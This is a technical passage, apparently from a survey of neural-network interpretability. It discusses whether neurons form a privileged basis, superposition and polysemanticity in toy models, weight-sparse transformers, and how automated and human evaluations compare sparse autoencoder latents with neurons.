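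These results support the mathematical argument, but they do not show that the network needed these particular axes. If the same rotation had been present from the start, training could have built the opposite rotation into the layer's weights. Rotation causes problems only when we apply it to weights that training has already fitted to the ReLUs. The experiments also measured only accuracy, not whether a person could describe what a neuron responds to.

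### Do separately trained networks arrive at the same neurons?

Two networks trained on the same task might end up with the same neurons in a different order. This would suggest that the neurons reflect the task and not the accidents of one training run, and researchers can test for it without a list of concepts. It would not prove that the neurons have clear meanings, since networks could share units that nobody can describe.

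Brown and colleagues tested it by pairing each neuron in a layer of one network with a neuron in the same layer of another. They looked for the pairing p that gives the largest total covariance over many inputs:

permutation correlation = max over p of Σᵢ Cov(aᵢ, a′ₚ₍ᵢ₎)

Here a and a′ are the activations in the two networks. The result would be near 1 if the networks had nearly the same neurons. For pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, it stayed well below 1 and hardly changed as the networks grew to 32 times their original width. It was also higher for two untrained networks than for two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths.

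Success at averaging the weights of wide networks is weak evidence that they learn the same neurons, because wide networks seem to tolerate noise well. Earlier researchers had reordered one network's neurons to match another's and then averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged network made less than 2% more errors than the originals, which gave some reason to expect a better match between their neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wide networks than in narrow ones when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

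Other results suggest that individual neurons in two networks partly correspond. Godfrey and colleagues joined parts of two networks with a layer that could only reorder and rescale n neurons, which gave it n adjustable numbers apart from the choice of order. They also tried a matrix of rank 1, which passes on a single weighted sum of the neurons and has 2n − 1 adjustable numbers. In their five-layer networks, reordering and rescaling still preserved more accuracy than the rank-1 matrix. Inside the blocks of a small ResNet, however, reordering and rescaling did worse than every alternative they tried.

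Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score that also works for layers of different sizes. A simpler method would match each neuron to its most similar partner and allow several neurons to share one. But this makes wide layers look similar to everything. Suppose layers X and Y have three neurons each, with nothing in common, and layer Z contains copies of all six. Both X and Y then match Z perfectly, though they don't match each other at all. Soft matching prevents this by giving every neuron a fixed budget. If the layers have N and M neurons, each neuron in the N-neuron layer has a weight of 1/N to distribute over possible partners, and each neuron in the M-neuron layer must receive exactly 1/M. The score is

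s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ × corr(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that neuron i gives to neuron j. In the example, X and Z now score 0.5. For layers of equal size, s is simply the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Khosla and Williams computed this score for pairs of image classifiers and recomputed it while gradually rotating the basis of one of them. The match was best with the original neurons and declined steadily as the rotation grew. This held in early and late layers, for networks with different random starting points, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image collections. They concluded that networks converge on similar, though not identical, neurons.

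This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result. For layers of equal size, the two scores measure almost the same thing, but each team compared them with a different baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matched neurons have an average correlation of 0.5 between two untrained networks and 0.4 between two trained ones, and that this falls to 0.3 if we rotate one of the trained networks. Brown and colleagues would conclude from the first two numbers that training has not brought the neurons closer together, while Khosla and Williams would conclude from the last two that trained neurons match better than arbitrary axes through the same activations.

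Rotation is the more relevant comparison for choosing a basis. It changes only the axes and preserves the distances between activation vectors, so any drop in interpretability must come from the axes. A comparison with untrained networks changes everything at once, and untrained neurons might match well for trivial reasons, such as many of them responding mainly to image brightness. The low permutation correlation does rule out the stronger claim that a task determines a unique set of neurons, so a label found in one network can't be expected to carry over neuron by neuron to another.

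Part of the mismatch between networks may start in their first layers. Brown and colleagues trained new networks on top of the frozen early blocks of an old one, with random starting weights everywhere else. Freezing just two blocks markedly raised the permutation correlation in both ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Later neurons seem to depend on more or less arbitrary details of what the early layers learn.

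Neurons in two networks can also match poorly even when the networks' features match well. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work through a case in which one network has a neuron for a single feature and another has a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, it is 1/√n.

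They then trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even counting only the features that both networks in a pair had stored, almost no neuron in one network had a similar mixture of features to a neuron in the other. When they compared the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, the soft matching score rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for the pair with 8, probably because those two networks had stored rather different features. Two networks with a low matching score between their neurons may therefore still share features.

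### Rotating the coordinates of language models

All these rotation experiments used image networks. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results carry over to language models, using 12 models that included versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They rotated the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons, so the argument from the nonlinearity does not apply.

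They ran 627 sentences through the models. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured the pair's correlation on other sentences. This correlation averaged 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is very small, but it is unlikely to be chance because the original coordinates did better in all 12 pairings. Since arbitrary axes match almost as well, a correlation of 0.27 would be weak evidence about the original coordinates without the rotated comparison.

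De Varda and colleagues also matched coordinates to properties people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original coordinates again did slightly better on average than the rotated ones. The gain in correlation ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight, sound and the other senses. Depending on the property, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed a gain.

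De Varda and colleagues tracked this difference through training using published snapshots of the Pythia models. Rotation made almost no difference (about 0.003) to the match between two untrained models. The difference grew to about 0.014 by the end of training, with most of the growth coming late. This fits the earlier evidence that training, perhaps through the Adam optimiser, gives the stream preferred coordinates. De Varda and colleagues add that a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons could take on those neurons' responses, though they have not tested this.

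These figures are not a good guide to MLP neurons, where the nonlinearity gives us reason to expect a larger effect. De Varda and colleagues report that in earlier work on vision networks, the original axes came much closer to the best possible match. They suggest that each coordinate may have to encode more in language models, because the same activations represent grammar, meaning and much else. The lack of a nonlinearity could also help explain the difference.

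They also used gradient descent to find the rotation whose axes best matched a given target, instead of drawing one at random. These axes beat the original coordinates in all 12 models on every target, and by a large margin when the target was the other models or the nameable properties. A single rotation fitted to all 16 language tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. The residual stream therefore has axes that suit these properties much better than its original coordinates do. Finding them took labelled examples of every property, which a sparse dictionary does not need.

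## If neurons are special, why do they take on several roles?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, even though an elementwise nonlinearity encourages features to line up with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to an opposing pressure towards superposition, which lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons.

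The earlier example shows the first pressure. French text pushes the activations in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and computer code pushes them in the direction (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. A ReLU changes the second direction to (0.8, 0), which is no longer at right angles to the first. If the two features lay along the neuron axes, the ReLU wouldn't change either direction.

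### Why rare features can share a dimension

To study the second pressure, Elhage and colleagues built a network whose only task is to compress a list of features and then restore it. The features are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly what there is to find. Each one is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list x into a shorter vector h, and then tries to recover x:

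h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and Wᵀ reads the features out along the same directions. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works it out for features that are independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The network can use the whole dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second. Its squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is on, so its average error is p.

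It can also store both features, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. Both results are correct. If both features are on, they cancel, and both outputs are 0 when they should be 1. This happens with probability p² and the error is 2, so the average error is 2p².

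| How often each feature is on | Error if one feature gets the dimension | Error if they share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.62 |

For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50. For features that are on most of the time, it makes the error worse. (A network that answers p instead of 0 for the missing feature has an error of p(1 − p), so sharing then pays only below one in three.)

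Sharing works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be h and −h, so whenever one feature was on, the other's output would be −1. Making the features rarer would not help, because this error would occur every time one of them appeared. Even the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, whatever p is.

Larger versions follow the same pattern. When features are common, the network gives separate dimensions to the most important ones and does not represent the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in other arrangements. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a different toy model in which each feature also gets a full dimension,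 part of one or none. In that model, as Shi and colleagues explain, sharing a dimension is beneficial only for features with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. An on–off feature meets this condition if, for example, it is on less than about 21% of the time.

So far h, like the residual stream, has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to it, which introduces the first pressure. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, neurons represented a few features each, and then more. Some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons.

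### Storing features is easier than computing with them

An MLP layer in a real network stores features and also uses its neurons to compute new ones. To test whether one neuron can help compute several features, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, or 200 in all. Each neuron served only one feature when the features were common, but several when they were rare enough, and the network then handled more features than it had neurons.

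Part of the method is for features to share a neuron unequally. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 for their absolute values. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the neuron's activation is ½. It adds 1 to the second output, which is right, and ¼ to the first, which should be 0. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the activation is 2. The neuron then adds 1 to the first output, which is right, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. Another neuron corrects this larger error by subtracting heavily from the second output whenever the first feature is on, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

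Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. If we looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most, we would see a single feature, and the others would show up at weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in real language models often show this pattern.

A layer also needs far more width to compute features than to store them. If only a few features are on at once, the number that a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must compute many logical ANDs, each of two particular inputs. A network design with a fixed number of layers of width m, and fixed precision, can handle every task of this kind only if the number of outputs is at most about m²/log m. The limit doesn't apply to a network built for just one such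 task.

Whether training finds these shared computations is less certain. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of 100 features. It did better than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and this at first seemed to prove that it shared computation. Later researchers found that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On the corrected task, a network trained on squared error ignored half the features. When the researchers used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So the choice of loss can determine whether neurons are shared or dedicated on the same task.

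A learned dictionary that recovers every stored feature may therefore still leave unexplained how the shared neurons computed them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a further problem with the connections between features. In the two-feature example above, the matrix WᵀW connects each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to the other with a weight of −1. If the features were French and code, a circuit diagram would show code suppressing French, though this is only a side effect of storing them together. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Some are as large as the useful weights, so ignoring small weights won't remove them all. Their note is preliminary, but the problem follows directly from the toy model and remains even if a dictionary finds the right features.

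### Polysemantic neurons can also be accidents

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a network having more features than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. At the random start of training, each feature has one neuron that happens to respond to it most. Training strengthens that response, and if something also favours sparse activity, this neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. If two features start with the same leading neuron, it may end up representing both.

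With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. In the researchers' model, the two features can keep sharing that neuron if its weights for them have opposite signs, which happens half the time, because the output ReLU then removes the interference, as in the two-feature example. The expected number of neurons shared by accident is therefore about n²/(4m), which is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons, and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. Experiments with these sizes matched the formula well.

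Accidental sharing did little harm in this model because no two features were ever on together. Features that sometimes occur together would interfere, and training might then separate them. The hidden layer also had no nonlinearity; instead, a penalty on the total size of its activations favoured its axes. The experiment therefore shows that accidental sharing is possible, but not that it is common in language models.

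Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger's *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives more reason to think that polysemantic neurons are sometimes avoidable. They randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. About eight features were on in each example. They called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest response to a single feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features.

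Jermyn and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates. The networks reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons and others mostly monosemantic ones. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU), which stop weak interference from activating them. When the researchers started all the biases at about −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

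However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, and even the most monosemantic ones kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons. Starting with negative biases was also less reliable when the task was to compute absolute values. The result shows that we can't infer a shortage of neurons from polysemanticity alone, but not how to avoid polysemanticity when neurons are scarce.

If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, we need a dictionary with more latents than the layer has neurons, and getting rid of polysemantic neurons would make the network perform worse. If polysemantic neurons are accidents, the layer has enough dimensions for all the features, so a much wider dictionary may divide the features more finely than the network does. We may also be able to train an equally good network whose neurons have clearer roles.

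In a real model, both causes may contribute, along with others. Shi and colleagues also mention features that don't align with the neuron axes, like French and code in the earlier example. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the texts that activate it contain the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and money. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

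### The case for leaving the neurons

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless treated superposition as the likely cause. Their case for sparse autoencoders rests on the premises that features are directions in activation space, that they are sparse, that they outnumber neurons, and that a sparse dictionary will find them.

The evidence that features are directions comes partly from older work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Interpretable neurons are also examples, since each neuron is a direction. But some features may need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles in a plane, and whose answers changed when experimenters edited that plane. An SAE can only approximate a circle with several separate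 directions. Researchers have not settled whether the circles themselves come from ordinary one-dimensional features that the layer has squeezed together.

Sparsity is easier to believe, because language models can state facts about people who appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens, and a feature for such a person must almost always be off. Sparsity also makes the dictionary's task possible. In a layer with 512 neurons, the dictionary has to work out the values of perhaps thousands of features from only 512 numbers. Countless combinations of feature values would fit those numbers, but far fewer do if only a handful of features can be on at once.

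Not all features are rare, though. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues mathematically that latents themselves become polysemantic when features often occur together. Common features can do so even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two uncorrelated features that are each on for half of inputs will occur together on a quarter of them.

The toy models make it plausible that there are more features than neurons, but nobody has counted the features of a real language model. To confirm it, we would have to show that the network holds more separately readable features than the layer has dimensions. As Shi and colleagues point out, finding polysemantic neurons is not enough, and neither is training a dictionary with more latents than neurons, since we choose the number of latents.

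The remaining premise, that a sparse dictionary will find the features, is the most disputed. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because its encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer, and a more powerful method might recover information that the network itself cannot access. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations are sparse sums of them and certain other conditions hold. The proof requires enough latents that, for each feature, at least one starts out close to that feature and to no other.

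Real activations may not meet such conditions, and if they don't, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values. The SAE still scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common tests. Such scores are weak evidence that an SAE's latents match the network's own features. Some latents may split a feature or absorb parts of others. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

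If latents are easier to understand than neurons and have predictable effects, they are useful for some purposes even if the third premise is wrong. But we need the fourth premise to say that they are the parts the network computes with, and so far that premise holds only under conditions that nobody has confirmed in a language model.

### Changing the network instead

Instead of learning a new basis for a finished network, we could train the network so that its neurons are clearer from the start. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this by replacing the usual activation function with

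SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, which is between 0 and 1. The largest inputs get most of the total, and raising one neuron's input lowers the other neurons' shares, which doesn't happen with an elementwise nonlinearity. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a feature spread over many neurons becomes weak.

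On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, removed this loss. The researchers then looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

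The normalisation step can undo much of the effect by enlarging small activations, which lets features spread over many neurons regain their strength. In an informal check, one of the researchers studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak activations had nothing to do with those words. The new function may therefore have hidden some features while making others clearer. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because it considered only strong activations.

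When Bricken and colleagues forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, they found a deeper problem, which is that polysemantic neurons can reduce the loss even without superposition. Suppose a text has one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, each of which calls for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A dictionary couldn't separate A from B here, because the neuron's activation is the same for both.

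The example limits how many neurons can be active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the neurons' connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

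They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks by removing as many units as possible (freezing each at its average activation) while keeping performance on each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another tells the two kinds apart. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

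Removing only the units in the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, which suggests that the models depend on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also finds that many of the remaining weights have a clear meaning individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in the small models, some units in the circuits responded to other things in the wider training data.

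A researcher who replicated the work in 2026 also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but argued that these circuits can misrepresent what the model does. The same search could find a circuit for a nonsense task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Some units also changed roles. One responded to female names in a circuit but to male names in the full model.

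In another test, the task was to choose "him" or "her", and the search for circuits used only sentences about one man and one woman. On sentences about two people of the same sex, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits almost always got it wrong. These circuits used a shortcut that the full model can't have relied on.

The replication froze removed units at zero instead of at their average activation, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Its criticism also concerns the search for circuits, so sparse training may still produce clearer neurons. Gao and colleagues have better evidence for another of their circuits, which computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from its opening brackets. They predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model made them.

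## Are latents easier to describe than neurons?

Researchers turned to latents partly because they hoped a short description could capture what each one responds to. A model can have hundreds of thousands of units, too many for people to describe and check by hand, so language models now write the descriptions and check them. Much of the evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons comes from the scores these checks produce.

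### How a description gets its score

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 some texts and one neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and a text, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers call this method simulation.

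*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced numerical predictions with yes–no questions. In its detection test, a scoring model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in the passage. In its fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the unit. Half the passages in the paper's comparisons activated the unit, so guessing would score about 0.5.

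With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 units, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. The cheaper tests do not seem to be worse. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts, their ratings had a higher rank correlation with fuzzing scores (0.69) than with simulation (0.60) or detection scores (0.59).

The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. One latent, which fires on words like "is" in certain contexts, was described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised the right kind of word when it was marked, but the description was too vague about context to predict which passages would activate the latent. Another latent, which responds to web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where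 the model must also predict which parts of the address activate the latent.

A description's score also depends on which texts are used to write and test it. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to legal contracts and weakly to recipes and football reports. If we write the description from the strongest activations, "legal contracts" will score very well on similar examples but fail on a test that includes the weak activations. Paulo and colleagues saw a mild form of this in latents when they tested descriptions on passages from every tenth of a latent's activation range. Descriptions based on the strongest examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those based on examples from the whole range.

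### Early comparisons favoured latents

Bricken and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid this problem, because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on strong activations. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from all of them. One author rated 412 intervals from 162 units without knowing which units were neurons. The ratings took into account how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit makes more likely.

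The median interval from a latent scored 12, and a score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Latents also did better than neurons when Claude wrote the descriptions and predicted activations from them.

In another test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is especially useful because it is about a unit's effects, and the SAE was trained only on activations, so its training could not have shaped the latents to have predictable effects.

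All these units came from a very small model with a single layer. The comparison also put sparse latents against neurons with all their weak activations included, which makes the neurons harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues tested much larger models and used thresholded neurons, keeping either the 32 or the 256 most active on each token. These are the median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
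|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained dictionary with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |
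| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A stricter threshold helped the neurons a little, but they still scored far below the latents. The Llama neurons did no better than an untrained dictionary. The test drew equally from each decile of a unit's activations, so a description had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones.

In the same month, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all of the approximately 459,000 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to propose several descriptions of each neuron from the texts that activate it most. A simulator then predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and the system keeps the description that yields the most accurate predictions. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

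This is consistent with the low scores that Paulo and colleagues found for neurons in the same model family, because a description can be as good as an expert's and still be poor if the neuron has no simple pattern to find. The two projects also used different texts and tests. Choi and colleagues made neurons much easier to search and study, but matching human descriptions of neurons does not show that neurons are as easy to describe as latents.

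*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a later paper that uses the database, warns against reading too much into its labels. The description of a single neuron has passed a test against that neuron's activations. The system also groups similar neurons and gives each group a title, but nobody tests these titles against any activations.

### A benchmark in which neurons nearly caught up

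Ye and colleagues ran neurons through SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, by treating the MLP layer as a dictionary. For the thresholded neurons, they kept only the ten with the largest absolute activations on each token. As a baseline, they used the neurons of networks with random weights. The table gives their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, each about halfway through its model. They had no transcoder for Llama.

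| Test | Model | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Thresholded neurons | Untrained neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description (higher is better) | Gemma | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| | Llama | 0.817 | – | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | Gemma | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| | Llama | 0.097 | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | Gemma | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
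| | Llama | 0.879 | – | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Removing spurious correlations (higher is better) | Gemma | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| | Llama | 0.219 | – | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

To produce the description score, GPT-4o summarised when a unit was active, then used its summary to label new texts as active or inactive. In both models, neurons scored about 0.07 below the SAE without thresholding and 0.01 below with it. The error margins are about ±0.25, so a difference of 0.01 is very weak evidence that SAE latents are easier to describe, although SAEs consistently scored slightly higher.

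The scores are useful only for comparing one kind of unit with another. Ye and colleagues describe testing each unit on 14 texts, exactly two of which activated it. A model that always answered "inactive" would therefore be right on 12 of the 14 texts and score 0.857, which is higher than any of the description scores in the table.

The thresholded neurons were about as easy to describe as the latents, but the comparison also favored them in one respect, because they left out much more of what the layer does. Only ten neurons are active on a typical token, compared with about 100 of the Gemma SAE's latents. Those ten neurons accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, while the SAEs accounted for 70% and 59%.

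A dictionary may have a latent for words that start with S, but if it also has a latent for "snake", the S latent may not activate on that word. The absorption test measures this fault by how much of the information about a word's first letter comes from such other units. Neurons had almost none of this problem, but the same was true of untrained neurons, which could not have learned a clean role for each letter. A low score can therefore mean that a layer has no letter units at all.

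Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a property, such as positive sentiment. It picks the units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier on them. According to the paper's text, neurons do as well as the SAE or slightly better on this test, but in its table the SAE is slightly ahead in both models. The thresholded neurons did worse than untrained ones, probably because thresholding sets many informative weak activations to zero.

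SAEs had their clearest lead in removing spurious correlations. In this test, a classifier learns to predict something like a person's profession from data in which profession and gender go together, so it picks up both. The researchers find the 20 units that contribute most to the gender signal, set them to zero, and test the classifier on balanced data:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

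If the original accuracy is 70%, the best possible is 90%, and removal brings it to 74%, the score is 0.2. The SAEs scored about 0.2 and neurons about 0.04. Ye and colleagues treat this test with caution because the score depends heavily on how many units are removed, and can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4.

They put more trust in a test called RAVEL, which checks whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. With every kind of unit, the other facts stayed the same at least 94% of the time, but the intended fact changed in only about 1% of cases or fewer. An edit that does nothing would also leave the other facts unchanged, so this result gives no reason to prefer either kind of unit.

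Ye and colleagues found that neurons were no easier to describe in larger models of the Pythia family. The number of neurons per layer rises from 2,048 in the smallest model to 20,480 in the largest, but the description score fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.693. Larger models may use their extra neurons to represent more things instead of separating the same things more cleanly.

### What a human reader saw

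One author also looked at 200 units from the same Gemma layer, 50 of each kind, without being told which kind each was. For each unit, the author read the ten texts that activated it most strongly and sorted it into one of three groups: units that respond to a surface pattern (such as the word "now"), units that respond to a concept (such as coasts or college degrees), and units with no clear pattern.

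| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Thresholded neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Almost the same number of SAE latents and neurons had a recognisable pattern. The transcoder had clearly more such units, and with 50 units in each group the difference is probably not due to chance. But most of its advantage came from surface patterns, and the number of concepts hardly differed between the four groups.

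The annotator also guessed where each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the ordinary neurons, which had small and very variable activations, but for only 13–28% of the other units, where random guessing would give 25%. The rating was therefore effectively blind only for the other units. The study also relied on a single annotator who was an author, a weakness it shares with Bricken and colleagues' human rating.

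In the two human studies, Bricken and colleagues' rater had confident explanations for most latents but none for the typical neuron, while Ye and colleagues' annotator found no pattern in about 70% of latents and a similar share of neurons. The studies used different models, dictionaries and standards. The choice of texts probably matters as well, because the ten texts that activate a neuron most strongly don't show whether it responds more weakly to other things. The similar shares in Ye and colleagues' study also don't mean that the latents and neurons are the same units, since few of the transcoder's latents closely matched a neuron.

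### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the effect of activation strength directly with a sort evaluation. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B. It then decides which of the two units another excerpt activates, so guessing would be right half the time. The test needs no written descriptions, so a clear unit can't fail just because a model described it badly.

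They ran 500 trials for each setting on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When the ten excerpts for each unit were those with the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents. When the excerpts came from ten equal slices of the unit's activations, from weakest to strongest, accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for latents.

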